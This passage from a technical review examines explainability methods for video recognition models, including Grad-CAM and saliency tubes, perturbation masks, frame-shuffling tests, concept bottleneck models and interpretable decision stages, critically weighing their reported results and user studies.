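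This could be because one frame is enough to answer the questions. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) suggests that some models are also part of the problem. Shuffling the frames barely affected models that combine video with a language model, but it sharply reduced the accuracy of video networks without one. The order of the frames evidently held useful information that the language-based models did not use.

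That paper goes too far in treating a near-zero change as definitive evidence that a model ignores order. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) points out that shuffling can change many individual answers while the gains and losses cancel out in the total. A weak model may also have little accuracy to lose. In *Watch, Don't Glance* (2026), shuffling lowered two models' scores by about 10 points each and a third's by only 1.5, but the third had scored just 15.4 points on ordered video.

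### Heatmaps and masks that extend through time

The easiest way to explain a video model is to draw a Grad-CAM heatmap for each frame. *Disentangling Where and When* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026) also describes temporal Grad-CAM, which combines the sizes of the gradients in each frame into a single number. It shows which frames mattered but not which parts of them.

*Saliency Tubes* (Stergiou, Kapidis and colleagues, 2019) describes a method similar to Grad-CAM for 3D convolutional networks, which detect small patterns across neighbouring frames as well as neighbouring pixels. The method takes the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, each of which has a time dimension. It multiplies each map by its weight for the class in the network's final layer, leaves out maps whose weight is below a threshold, and adds up the rest. Stretching the result to the size of the clip gives a heatmap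 for every frame.

Stergiou and colleagues compared a 3D network with one that processes frames separately, using a clip in which someone stirs food, mainly midway through. The frame-by-frame network's heatmap was active throughout the clip, while the 3D network's was active only in the frames with movement. They conclude that 3D networks rely on motion. That may be right, but the heatmap is weak evidence for it, because a hand stirring a pot also looks different from a hand at rest, so a network could pick out the same frames by their appearance.

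Such maps can also be coarse in time. In a clip of someone opening a door, the Saliency Tube stayed bright where the door had been, even after the door had left the picture. Stergiou and colleagues interpret this as attention to the area of the movement, but blurring in time could produce the same effect. *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that, for a 3D network that takes 16 frames, Grad-CAM's map has an eighth of the original time resolution, or two time steps for the whole clip.

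Other tools learn a mask by trial and error. Extremal Perturbation, originally a method for images, looks for the small region that best preserves the model's output when blur covers everything else. For a video X and a class c, it solves

maximise p(c | X with mask M kept sharp), where M covers a share v of the video.

Smoothing each frame's mask separately can give some frames too much of this area and others hardly any. *Towards Visually Explaining Video Understanding Networks with Perturbation* (2020) introduced STEP, which adds a penalty that favours masks made of small ellipsoids in space and time, so the preserved regions form tubes that change gradually from frame to frame. Li and colleagues run the search with v set to 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% and add the four masks to make a heatmap.

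The network could still be confident when only 5% of the video was left sharp, and on basketball clips the preserved region could be the backboard instead of the player. This is useful evidence of static bias because the test runs the network on the reduced clip. But STEP did worse on Something-Something V2, where movement matters most. With a 3D network, its insertion score was 0.39, while Grad-CAM, whose maps barely changed over time, scored 0.54 (higher is better). Li and colleagues suggest that the network depends on regions that continue through time. They also note that inserting large connected blocks may restore the network's output faster, in which case Grad-CAM's score is higher partly because its maps are blurry.

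### What happens when frames are removed

Masking pixels does not show whether a video model uses the order of frames, so some tests alter whole frames. Each type of alteration has a side effect that could itself change the model's output.

- **Blanking** a frame makes the clip unlike anything in the training data. It also adds a flash that was not there before.
- **Shuffling** keeps every object in view but creates movements that never happened, since a hand may jump back and forth. It can also fail to remove a movement. Stirring is circular, so a shuffled clip of it may still look like stirring.
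- **Freezing** replaces a frame with a copy of a neighbour. The movement stops, but anything that only the replaced frame showed is lost, and there is a jump wherever the copies of one frame meet the copies of another.

These side effects can be larger than the effect a researcher wants to measure. *What Makes a Video a Video* (Huang et al., 2018) compared crude ways of removing motion with two methods designed to avoid such artefacts. One generates replacement frames without class information, and the other selects frames. With these methods, the estimated effect of motion fell from 25% to 6% on UCF101, a collection of action videos, and from 15% to 5% on Kinetics.

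Removing a frame also removes what it shows, which may matter more than its position in the sequence. The questions in *Moment-Video* (2026) are about brief events. Shuffling the frames lowered the accuracy of three models by 2.4 to 7.9 points. On a subset of the questions, removing the frames that showed the event lowered it by 7.7 to 15.0 points. A map of important frames can therefore be correct even if the model does not use their order.

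### Separate masks for where and when

Kolarik, Sarnovsky and colleagues (2023) observed in their survey, *Explainability of deep learning models in medical video analysis*, that explanation techniques treat space and time together and do not distinguish the role of movement. Vasu and colleagues tried to separate the two in a method published in November 2026. The method learns an appearance mask, with a value for every pixel of every frame, and a motion mask, with one value per frame.

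The method works on eight frames from a clip. It heavily blurs pixels outside the appearance mask and replaces each frame outside the motion mask with a copy of the nearest frame that the mask keeps. In a clip of someone pouring water, for example, the motion mask kept frames 3 and 6, counting from 0, so frames 0 to 4 show frame 3 and frames 5 to 7 show frame 6.

An optimiser adjusts both masks together over 500 steps to preserve the classifier's prediction while keeping the masks within a size limit. A separation penalty applies when the appearance mask marks anything in frames that the motion mask drops. On kitchen videos, the classifiers have separate outputs for the noun ("plate") and the verb ("put down"). Vasu and colleagues intend the noun to guide the appearance mask and the verb to guide the motion mask. Something-Something V2 has no such split, so there they steer the motion mask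 towards frames with a lot of optical flow, a measure of how far pixels move between frames.

They tested the method on 200 clips from Something-Something V2 and on kitchen video filmed from the cook's point of view, with 9,385 clips from EPIC-Kitchens-55 and 400 from EGTEA Gaze+. The classifiers were a convolutional network (TSM) and a transformer (TimeSformer). For comparison, they added a motion mask to Extremal Perturbation and to STEP. The table gives the share of clips in which removing the evidence chosen by the motion mask changed the prediction, so higher is better.

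| Dataset and classifier | Vasu and colleagues | Extremal Perturbation | STEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGTEA, TSM | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| EGTEA, TimeSformer | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| EPIC-Kitchens, TSM | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| EPIC-Kitchens, TimeSformer | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Something-Something, TSM | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Something-Something, TimeSformer | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The advantage is large on kitchen videos but disappears on Something-Something V2, where the method scores about the same as its rivals on TSM and lower than both on TimeSformer. With TSM, the frames that the mask kept preserved the original prediction in only 13% of Something-Something V2 clips, compared with 99% on EGTEA.

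Even the 0.82 is hard to interpret. The motion mask behind it kept about 38% of the frames, while STEP's kept about 82%. Removing the smaller selection changed far more predictions than removing the larger one, which is odd if only timing matters. The separation penalty may explain this, because it leaves the dropped frames almost entirely blurred, and the paper's deletion test for motion starts from this blurred clip. Once the kept frames are removed, the clip may contain little except blur. In one experiment on EGTEA, adding the penalty cut the motion deletion score from 0.48 to 0.08 (lower is better). If the 0.82 comes from clips blurred in the same way, it partly measures the loss of appearance.

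The noun and verb gradients also do not divide neatly between the appearance and motion masks, as Vasu and colleagues acknowledge. They measured the size of each output's gradient on each mask at the end of the optimisation, using 200 EGTEA clips. In the median clip, the verb's gradient on the appearance mask was 0.85 times the noun's, and the noun's gradient on the motion mask was 1.23 times the verb's. Keeping the two objectives separate still helps somewhat, since merging them made the deletion scores worse for both masks.

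On Something-Something V2, the motion mask correlates with movement partly because optical flow guides it. In a test on 50 clips, the correlation between the mask and the flow was 0.37 with this guidance and −0.21 without it.

The comparison also depends on the metric. The method often scores worse than others on insertion, but Vasu and colleagues argue that insertion favours larger masks. They tested this with artificial masks in which 90% of the selected positions came from the top of a gradient ranking. Enlarging these masks from 5% to 60% of the video raised the insertion score by 61% but improved the deletion score by only 10%. Vasu and colleagues therefore rely mainly on deletion.

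Li and colleagues had made the opposite choice. In their tests, deletion rated random maps above Grad-CAM, apparently because scattered holes disrupt a network even when they miss the important regions. Deletion can also reward a useless explanation. Vasu and colleagues found that a very small separation penalty gave near-zero deletion scores on Something-Something V2, but only because the motion mask had collapsed. Neither score is enough to show that a mask has found the right frames.

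### A verb that may not need movement

The masks look more useful for finding suspicious predictions. Vasu and colleagues grouped 200 EGTEA clips by predicted verb and looked for verbs with high confidence and few kept frames. For "wash", the motion mask kept 0.8 of the eight frames on average, while the classifier was about 90% confident. The classifier may be recognising washing from the sink and the running water. "Cut" came next, with 1.4 frames and 85% confidence.

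Only five clips had the prediction "wash", and an average below one means that the mask kept no frame in at least one of them. When that happens, the paper's formula replaces each frame with a nearby one, so the clip can still contain movement. Vasu and colleagues rightly present the result as a reason to investigate. They suggest filling the whole clip with its most informative frame. If the classifier remains confident of "wash", it does not need the movement. A second test would keep the sink and hands in view but change how the hands move.

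### Recurring concepts inside video transformers

Masks describe one clip at a time, whereas Video Transformer Concept Discovery (VTCD) looks for patterns that recur inside a network across many clips, without anyone naming them in advance. In *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024) run 30 videos through a transformer and record the features of each attention head, a unit that combines information from different places and times. They divide each video into tubelets, which are connected regions of space and time with similar features, then cluster similar tubelets from different videos. Each cluster is a candidate concept, which a person can inspect by viewing its regions.

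VTCD ranks concepts by hiding them and measuring how much the network's performance drops. Hiding one concept at a time has little effect because transformers are robust to small removals, so VTCD hides large random sets of concepts, thousands of times, and scores each concept by the average drop in performance when it was hidden.

For the class "dropping something into something", the top concept in one network followed the object until someone dropped it, and then covered both the object and the container. Another concept covered only the container. Across four networks trained in different ways, early layers tended to encode position and middle layers tended to encode individual objects. In some of these networks, deeper layers followed events, such as an object's path into a container.

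The rankings have some practical value. Kowal and colleagues removed the third of attention heads ranked least important for six classes of spilling, and accuracy on those classes rose from 37.1% to 41.4%. This suggests that the ranking finds heads those classes don't need, but it doesn't show how the removal affected the other 168 classes. VTCD works less well for concepts that are spread across the picture, because its tubelets are compact.

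A concept that follows a moving object raises the same problem as the heatmap that followed the knife. The network may have a feature for the movement, or it may have one that detects the object separately in each frame.

### A test for features that need more than one frame

In *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test* (October 2026), Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich present a way to distinguish static features from temporal ones. They call a feature static if a single frame determines its value, and temporal if it needs several. Their test videos show a white ball moving on a plain grey background, so only the ball's position changes between frames. They check whether a feature's value rises and falls with some property of the movement, such as speed.

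A static feature can match speed by chance in one video. The test avoids this by varying where the ball starts. Suppose the ball moves along a line at speeds 1, 1 and 4 in three successive frames, which average 2, and a static feature equals 1 when the ball is at a certain spot and 0 otherwise. The covariance between the feature and the speed depends on when the ball reaches that spot:

- in the first frame, (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3
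- in the second frame, (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3
- in the third frame, (4 − 2)/3 = +2/3

Each case corresponds to one starting point, and the starting points are equally likely, so the covariances cancel. Li and colleagues prove that this holds for every static feature, as long as the ball can also start far enough outside the picture. If the average covariance over many videos is clearly different from zero, the feature is not static. Chance can still produce a large average in a finite sample, so they use a strict threshold that accounts for the number of features tested.

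They applied the test to the final layers of three video transformers, using 3,000 videos and five properties: speed, horizontal velocity, vertical velocity, size of acceleration, and direction. It flagged 28.7% of the individual numbers in V-JEPA2's final layer and 55.5% in TimeSformer's. For VideoMAE, the share was 70.3% before training on Something-Something V2 and 92.1% after. As a control, they tested DINOv2, an image network that processes each frame separately and so cannot have temporal features, and the test flagged none of its numbers.

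This is strong evidence that the video networks encode movement, but the percentages do not measure how much. In an artificial representation with known contents, the test flagged every direction whose temporal share was 0.0063%, so a feature that is almost entirely static could count as temporal. A feature flagged for acceleration may instead encode something related to it. The test can also miss temporal features, including any that respond to changes other than a ball's movement.

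To test whether the networks use these features, Li and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder for each network. This second model rewrites a layer's numbers as a longer list in which few entries are active at once. They erased the directions of the flagged entries and measured accuracy on 1,740 clips from Something-Something V2. They repeated this with equal numbers of entries that showed little sign of being temporal, and with random unflagged entries.

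| Network | Nothing erased | Temporal erased | Static erased | Random erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE, trained on the dataset | 62.9% | 57.2% | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| V-JEPA2 | 68.1% | 57.8% | 54.0% | 56.2% |
| TimeSformer | 49.5% | 46.0% | 45.5% | 49.0% |

VideoMAE was the only model in which erasing temporal features reduced accuracy the most. In V-JEPA2, erasing static or even random features reduced accuracy more. The test may have missed the temporal features that matter for handling objects, or the autoencoders may have represented them badly.

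A later stage may also work out the movement from static features. If one feature responds to a ball on the left and another to a ball on the right, a classifier that receives both for each frame can infer the direction of travel. Li and colleagues point out that DINOv2 performs respectably on Something-Something V2 in this way, although none of its features spans more than one frame.

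## How is a transparent decision stage built on a deep network, and does it help?

A heatmap or mask highlights parts of the data, but people have to infer how the network used them. In a two-stage system, people can read the final rule, but how much they learn from it depends on its inputs. Engineers can get these inputs by training a network to output named concepts, fitting concepts to an existing network, or using the network's unnamed features directly.

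### Training a network to output concepts

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, use training examples with a label for each concept and one for the answer. They resize one layer of an ordinary image network to have one neuron per concept, and train each of these neurons to match its concept's label. Everything up to and including that layer is the feature extractor f, and everything after it is the decision stage h, so the output is again h(f(x)). Only training requires concept labels. For a new image, f predicts the concepts and h computes the answer from those predictions.

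They compare three ways of training the two parts. Independent training fits f to the concept labels and separately fits h to predict the answer from the true concept labels. Sequential training fits f in the same way, but then fits h to f's predictions. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts.

A small λ lets f change the concept scores to improve the answer, even if the scores then match their named concepts less well. When λ is zero, the system is an ordinary network.

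Suppose the kitchen extractor never scores "chopping motion" above 0.5, even when someone is plainly chopping. Independent training learns the weight for motion from labels of 0 and 1. If that weight is 3, the motion term will never exceed 1.5 in use. Sequential training fits the weight to the extractor's scores, so it can double the weight to 6 to compensate.

Koh and colleagues tested the designs on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays on a four-level scale, using ten features that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs. The other was to identify 200 species of bird from 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour. Lower numbers are better in every column:

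| Training | Arthritis grade (root mean square error) | Wrong species | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The standard network has no concept layer, so its last figure comes from linear classifiers that predict the attributes from its internal features.

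On the X-rays, the concept layer did not reduce accuracy, but the decision stage was a small three-layer neural network, which people can't read. The bird system had a linear decision stage, and it made more mistakes than the standard network under all three kinds of training. Even this linear stage is large, with 112 weights for each of 200 species, or 22,400 in all. With an error rate of 3.4%, the system also gets nearly four of the 112 attributes wrong in an average photograph.

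### Correcting a concept by hand

In an intervention, a person replaces a predicted concept score with a corrected value, and h computes the answer again. For example, if the extractor scores a blurry clip 0.9 for knife, 0.8 for carrot and only 0.1 for motion, the kitchen rule gives 1.8 + 0.8 + 0.3 − 3 = −0.1, so the system does not report carrot-cutting. If someone watches the clip, sees the chopping and changes the motion score to 1, the rule gives 2.6 and the system reports carrot-cutting.

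Koh and colleagues simulated interventions by replacing some of the wrong concept predictions with the true labels. Accuracy rose well above that of the standard network. They also trained a network to predict the concepts alongside the answer, without making the answer depend on them. This network had the lowest error on birds, 16.2%, but correcting its concept scores doesn't change its answer, because no later step uses them.

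How well a correction works depends on the training method. If sequential training has given motion a weight of 6, correcting the motion score to 1 adds 6 to the total, although motion contributed no more than 3 in any training clip. One correction could then outweigh all the other evidence. Koh and colleagues found that a training method that is more accurate without interventions can be less accurate with them.

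A linear decision stage also shows exactly how the output would change if a score changed, which attributions often get wrong. Under the kitchen rule, raising the motion score by 0.1 raises the result by 0.3, whatever the other scores are. This relationship is between scores inside the model. Koh and colleagues imagine a model that uses swelling to grade arthritis, where swelling accompanies the disease without causing it. Correcting the model's swelling score could make the grade more accurate, but treating a patient's swelling would not change the arthritis.

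The simulated gains also don't account for the effort of obtaining the true labels. Radiologists use the ten X-ray features directly when they assess the grade, so a radiologist who had checked all ten would already have done most of the work of assigning the grade.

### Adding concepts to a finished network

Few datasets come with 112 labels per photograph. A post-hoc concept bottleneck model avoids the need for them by leaving a trained network frozen and adding a concept layer on top. (The name refers to when engineers add the layer. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, the layer changes how the system reaches its answer.)

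One way to find the concepts is to use TCAV's concept activation vectors. An engineer uses a small, separate set of labelled pictures to compute the direction v that represents "striped" in a late layer of the network. If a new image has features z at that layer, its score for "striped" is v·z. With v = (0.6, 0.8) and z = (2, 1), the score is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. The engineer repeats this for each concept and fits a linear layer from the scores to the classes. This linear layer makes a new decision, whereas TCAV used the directions to test an existing one.

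A vision-language model can replace the labelled pictures. It learns from captioned images to give an image and a fitting description similar lists of numbers. The similarity between a photograph and the words "tennis court" then serves as the label for that concept.

Neither method helps if the frozen network has not kept the information needed for the concept. Linear classifiers on Koh and colleagues' standard bird network got 9.3% of the attributes wrong, almost three times the error rate of a network trained to predict those attributes. The standard network was trained only to identify species, and one trained on captions may well retain more of the information.

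Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, note that post-hoc versions typically need a residual connection to reach competitive accuracy. This is a second path that carries the unnamed features around the concepts:

y = h(c) + r(z),

where c is the list of concept scores and r is a further model fitted to the features z. If h(c) is −0.4 and r(z) is 1.2, the system answers yes although the readable part points to no. A user who corrects a concept changes only h(c), which may not be enough to change the answer.

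### Sparse layers and trees on unnamed features

Some designs skip the concepts and fit the decision stage straight to the deep features. To keep it short, engineers add a penalty to the training objective:

prediction error + λ × (sum of the absolute weights).

Reducing a weight from 0.1 to 0 lowers the penalty as much as reducing one from 5 to 4.9. Training therefore sets many small weights to exactly zero, and the few that remain are easier to inspect.

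Someone still has to work out what each surviving feature responds to. Renati (2026), in *Explainable Multi-class Classification Framework on Video using Interpretable Deep Learning Techniques*, used a sparse autoencoder to represent each frame of an actor's face as a long list of features, few of them active at once, and used a running average to combine the predictions for single frames. For one frame of a neutral face, the most active feature was number 21,964. The pictures that activated it most had the area between the eyebrows in common. A person might call the feature "relaxed brow", but that name is a guess from examples, and nobody trained the feature to match it. The system tended to label neutral and positive clips as negative.

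*Making decision trees accurate again* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) turns a network's last layer into a tree. That layer stores one list of weights per class, and a class's score is the sum of the deep features multiplied by those weights. Wan and colleagues repeatedly merge the classes with the most similar lists, which produces a tree with single classes at the ends and broad groups near the top. At each branch, the system computes a weighted sum for each side and follows the side with the larger sum.

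Suppose there are two deep features, and the weights are (3, 0) for cat, (2, 1) for dog and (−2, 2) for truck. Cat and dog merge first, and the average of their weights, (2.5, 0.5), represents the pair. For a photograph with features (1, 3.5), the ordinary last layer scores cat 3, dog 5.5 and truck 5, so it predicts "dog". The tree first compares the pair's score, 4.25, with truck's score, 5, so it predicts "truck". To reduce such errors, Wan and colleagues train the network further with a penalty for each wrong branch taken.

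The trees came within 1% of the original networks' accuracy on three datasets of small images. On ImageNet they reached 75.3%, within 2% of the original networks and about 14 points above the best earlier tree-based method.

For a picture of a cat, such a tree outputs "animal, chordate, carnivore, cat". The names come from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by meaning. Wan and colleagues choose them after building the tree, by looking up what the classes below each branch have in common. They test a name on classes absent from the training data, for instance by counting how many pictures of elephants go to the "animal" side. For ImageNet, they could name only some of the branches. Each branch is still a weighted sum of unnamed features, and Wan and colleagues found that context, colour and shape also affect which way a picture goes. The name "animal" describes the pictures on that side,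 but the network may be sorting them partly by the grass in the background.

### Stick figures as concepts for movement

Movement is hard to include in a list of concepts because most people can recognise a golf swing but would struggle to describe one in words. *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents DANCE, a system that uses moving stick figures as concepts, together with named objects and scenes.

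To find movement concepts, the method selects short clips around key moments in the training videos, locates the person's joints in every frame, and groups similar sequences of joint positions. Each group becomes a concept, illustrated by the sequence nearest its centre. For objects and scenes, GPT-4o lists what usually appears in each action and where it takes place, and a vision-language model scores how well each training video matches each answer. None of this requires labelling videos by hand. Linear layers then learn to predict all these concepts from the features of a frozen video network, and a sparse linear layer classifies the action from these predictions.

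Lee and colleagues compared DANCE with an ordinary classifier on the same video network. DANCE was slightly more accurate on KTH (91.1% against 89.7%) and Penn Action (98.1% against 97.8%), but less accurate on HAA-100 (70.7% against 73.5%) and UCF-101 (87.5% against 88.4%).

Lee and colleagues used the stick figures to label the training videos, but DANCE does not track joints when it classifies a new video. It computes the movement scores from the same features as the scene scores. If everyone who serves a ball in the training videos is on a tennis court, the system could score the serving motion by recognising the court. When Lee and colleagues played a video of someone bowing backwards in time, the top concepts changed to movements that resembled standing up. The order of the frames therefore affected the movement scores in that clip, but a single clip is weak evidence.

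The readable weights also made repairs possible. On a version of UCF-101 with altered backgrounds, DANCE often detected the right movement for volleyball spiking, but that movement had a weight of zero for the class and so didn't affect the prediction. Setting the weight to 1 corrected the predictions for 98 clips and made one wrong. With similar edits for golf and tennis swings, accuracy rose from 77.7% to 82.0% without retraining. A heatmap might have suggested that the system relied on backgrounds, but it has no weights to edit.

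In a user study, participants saw a video with two explanations, one from DANCE and one from another method, and chose the one that better helped them understand the prediction. They chose DANCE more than 70% of the time, including over VTCD, the post-hoc tool that finds recurring regions in video transformers. This preference is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness, by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard.

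Vasu and colleagues point out that, unlike DANCE, their masks work on any trained classifier without retraining and don't depend on a fixed list of concepts. Because they don't need such a list, the masks can handle actions that no person performs or where something hides the body.

### Following each concept through a video

DANCE gives each concept a single score for the whole video. *Concepts in Motion* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) introduced MoTIF, which also records when a concept appears. A vision-language model generates phrases for the objects and actions in some training videos. MoTIF then cuts each video into short windows and measures how well each window matches each phrase, which gives a table with one row per window and one column per concept.

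An attention step lets each score draw on other scores in the same column. The score for "bow" in one window can therefore depend on "bow" in another, but not on "shoot". A sparse linear layer turns each row into class scores, and MoTIF combines the scores ℓₜ from the separate windows with

τ log Σ exp(ℓₜ/τ).

The combined score stays close to the highest window score. With τ = 1, for example, scores of 5, 1 and 0 combine to 5.02. A user can trace the answer back to particular concepts in particular windows.

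When Knab and colleagues let the concepts mix in the attention step instead of keeping the columns separate, accuracy on Something-Something V2 rose by up to 10.1 points, but a column then no longer stood for one concept. Even the separate version has a normalisation step that links the columns slightly.

MoTIF reached 87.0% accuracy on artificial sequences that could be told apart only by the order of their events. Shuffling the sequences lowered accuracy to 21.1%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Shuffling the windows of real videos made much less difference, lowering accuracy from 30.0% to about 27% on Something-Something V2 and by less than three points on three other datasets. MoTIF can therefore use order, but it gets most of its answers on these videos without it. However, shuffling windows leaves any movement inside a window intact.

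Knab and colleagues also tested interventions on the Breakfast and HMDB51 datasets. Setting the four most influential concepts to zero left the prediction unchanged in only 2.8% of Breakfast clips and 14.2% of HMDB51 clips, while removing four random concepts left more than 90% of predictions unchanged. They then tried to correct 30 misclassified clips by hand, choosing clips for which the right class was among the system's top five. Changing up to four concepts throughout the clip fixed 80% of the mistakes on Breakfast and 83% on HMDB51. In one UCF-101 clip, MoTIF mistook applying lipstick for shaving a beard, and setting "barber chair" to zero corrected it.

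These repair rates come from a weaker test than Koh and colleagues' interventions, which insert true labels. Here an edit succeeds if it produces the right class, even if the new scores don't describe the clip. Someone who knows the right class can often produce it by changing four influential concepts.

### Prototypes at several levels

Gulshad, Long and van Noord (2023), in *Hierarchical Explanations for Video Action Recognition*, compare a video with stored regions of training videos, each spanning several frames. They keep prototypes for the action itself, such as rafting, for its parent category, water sports, and for the wider category of sports. If d is the distance between the features of a region and those of a prototype, the similarity is

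log[(d² + 1)/(d² + ε)],

where ε is a small constant. It is large for a close match and falls towards zero as the distance grows.

In one video of a cyclist, the system correctly classified the clips where it matched tyres and handlebars. It answered "horse riding" in a clip where the matching prototypes showed grass and barriers, and "horse racing" in another where they showed a grassy field. A user can see from these matches that the background caused the errors. The system identified the parent category, "riding sports", correctly throughout.

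The last step is harder to follow than a weighted sum. It places the similarities in a curved space where related actions lie close together, then picks the nearest action. A person can look at the matching regions but would struggle to work out the answer from them by hand.

### What a readable stage costs in accuracy

Rudin's case for replacing black boxes depends on finding a readable model that is just as accurate. How close these systems come varies greatly with the task. The table gives the share of images or videos that each classified correctly:

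| Source | Task | Opaque network | Two-stage system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues, joint training | Bird species | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Galliamov and colleagues, joint training | Bird species | 91.9% | 70.8% |
| Galliamov and colleagues, joint training | Animals (AwA2) | 89.3% | 87.6% |
| Galliamov and colleagues, joint training | Objects (aPY) | 86.6% | 79.7% |
| Lee and colleagues | Actions (HAA-100) | 73.5% | 70.7% |
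| Gulshad and colleagues | Actions (UCF-101) | 87.9% | 86.2% |
| Gulshad and colleagues | Actions (ActivityNet) | 69.2% | 66.5% |
| Knab and colleagues | Actions (UCF-101) | 99.6% | 98.0% |
| Knab and colleagues | Something-Something V2 | 76.8% | 40.4% |

On the same bird photographs, the concept model trailed the opaque network by 2 points in Koh and colleagues' study and by 21 in Galliamov and colleagues'. The second study had a much better opaque network and a worse concept model. Galliamov and colleagues tried seven concept-based designs on the birds, with accuracies from 63.9% to 76.1%. A penalty intended to reduce leakage, by limiting how much information about the image the concept scores carry, raised the best result to 77.8%, still 14 points behind the opaque network. On aPY, the same penalty raised the jointly trained model from 79.7% to 86.0%, nearly closing the gap.

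Knab and colleagues' opaque network is a separate system, VideoMAE V2, so the gaps they report do not show how much the concept layer alone lowers accuracy. Accuracy also depends heavily on the encoder. On HAA-100, MoTIF scored 61.3% with a small encoder and 89.9% with a large one, while DANCE, which uses a different network, scored 70.7%. Fine-tuning an encoder on Something-Something V2 raised MoTIF's accuracy on that dataset to 44.8%, still far below VideoMAE V2's 76.8%.

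The list of concepts also limits what the decision stage can distinguish. If "hand", "cup" and "pushing" get the same scores whichever way the cup moves, no decision stage can recover the direction from them, and many classes in Something-Something V2 depend on direction. A list of concepts loses much less information on tasks where objects and settings are enough to identify the class.

### A cooking-video system that answers questions

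In Roy and colleagues' kitchen system, the image network GoogLeNet labels each frame. A probabilistic model then treats these labels as readings from an unreliable sensor and estimates the true labels.

The probabilistic model is a cutset network, which begins like a decision tree. The top branch might split on whether "cut" is true, and each side has a probability. At the end of each path, a small model covers the remaining labels, each of which depends directly on at most one of the others. Multiplying the probabilities along a path by those from the model at its end gives the probability of a whole set of labels. If "cut" has probability 0.9, "carrot" has probability 0.8 given "cut", and "cutting board" has probability 0.9 given both, the probability of all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648.

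In a conditional cutset network, classifiers such as logistic regression compute the probabilities from GoogLeNet's predictions. Roy and colleagues train these classifiers on those predictions, much as in sequential training. A dynamic conditional cutset network also takes account of the labels in the previous frame, so a label is unlikely to change from carrot to orange for a single frame. Exact calculation over a long video is impractical, so the system estimates the probabilities from 100 random sequences of labels, which it builds frame by frame.

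A user can then ask, "Does the person cut a carrot?" The system groups neighbouring frames with the same most probable activity into segments and answers yes if an entire activity matches the question. It gives three kinds of explanation:

- It highlights the matching segments of the video. After a "no", it shows partial matches, such as someone washing a carrot.
- It ranks the most probable combinations of action, object and location in a segment, for example cutting a carrot on a board, then cutting a carrot on a plate, then cutting an orange on a plate.
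- It gives a confidence for each part, such as 100% for "cut" and 60% for "carrot".

A user who keeps seeing "orange" ranked below "carrot" might realise that the system confuses the two, perhaps because of their colour. The explanations come from the same probabilities as the answer, so there is no separate explainer whose output could differ from the model's. They do not cover GoogLeNet, so they cannot show a user why it detected a carrot.

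Roy and colleagues measured accuracy with the Jaccard index, the number of labels that the predicted and true sets share divided by the number that appear in either. If the system predicts "cut, orange, board" and the true labels are "cut, carrot, board", the index is 2/4, or 0.5.

| Videos | GoogLeNet alone | With cutset network, each frame separately | With dynamic cutset network |
|---|---|---|---|
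| Cooking | 0.861 | 0.856 | 0.867 |
| Laboratory | 0.630 | 0.756 | 0.831 |

The readable stage improved accuracy greatly on the laboratory video but hardly at all on the cooking videos. Roy and colleagues suggest that the laboratory's bottles and test tubes look too alike for GoogLeNet to distinguish, which leaves more errors for the readable stage to correct. The test sets contained only three cooking videos and one laboratory video. Because the 11,743 laboratory frames all come from that one video, they are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent frames would be. GoogLeNet also processes each frame separately, and a network that processes several frames together might have left less room for improvement. Roy and colleagues did not set out to compare their system with such networks.

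### Did the explanations help people?

Roy and colleagues recruited 80 people online, almost none of whom worked with computers or data, and asked each of them 20 yes-or-no questions about four cooking videos. Everyone could watch the videos and see the system's answers, and half also saw the three kinds of explanation. The researchers chose questions so that the system was right on 80% of them, because at its normal accuracy people would have seen too few mistakes. After removing two outliers, they analysed 38 people with explanations and 40 without.

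People with explanations were faster, averaging 517 seconds against 986 for those without. These figures are almost certainly totals for all 20 questions, or about 26 seconds a question against 49. The paper gives them as times per question, but at that rate the 20 questions would take hours, and the sessions lasted 25 to 55 minutes. People with explanations also made fewer errors, 9.7% against 13.1%. Both groups did better than the 20% error rate they would have had by accepting every answer.

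The next table divides all the questions by whether the system was right and what the user did:

| | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| System right, user agreed | 74.6% | 70.6% |
| System right, user disagreed | 5.4% | 9.4% |
| System wrong, user corrected it | 15.7% | 16.3% |
| System wrong, user agreed | 4.3% | 3.8% |

The whole improvement comes from questions the system answered correctly, where people with explanations were less likely to overrule it by mistake. They were no better at noticing its errors, catching 78% of them compared with 81% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Roy and colleagues conclude that the explanations led to appropriate trust. That conclusion fits the cases where the system was right well enough, but in a hospital or a laboratory people would want explanations mainly to help them catch its errors.

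The control group had no explanations, so the study does not compare this design with post-hoc tools. People in that group had to search the video themselves, while the others could click on a highlighted segment to jump to it. A post-hoc tool that marked the important frames might have saved as much time.

*Explainable Activity Recognition in Videos*, by Roy, Nourani and colleagues, reports less encouraging results from a harder task, in which 110 people used the system to check whether cooks had followed a set of kitchen rules. People who began with rules the system handled well made significantly more errors than those who began with rules that exposed its weaknesses, apparently because they kept relying on it when it was wrong. The second group underestimated how accurate the system was on the things it did well. Both effects occurred whether or not people saw explanations.

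## Does a readable decision stage explain anything if its inputs come from an opaque network?

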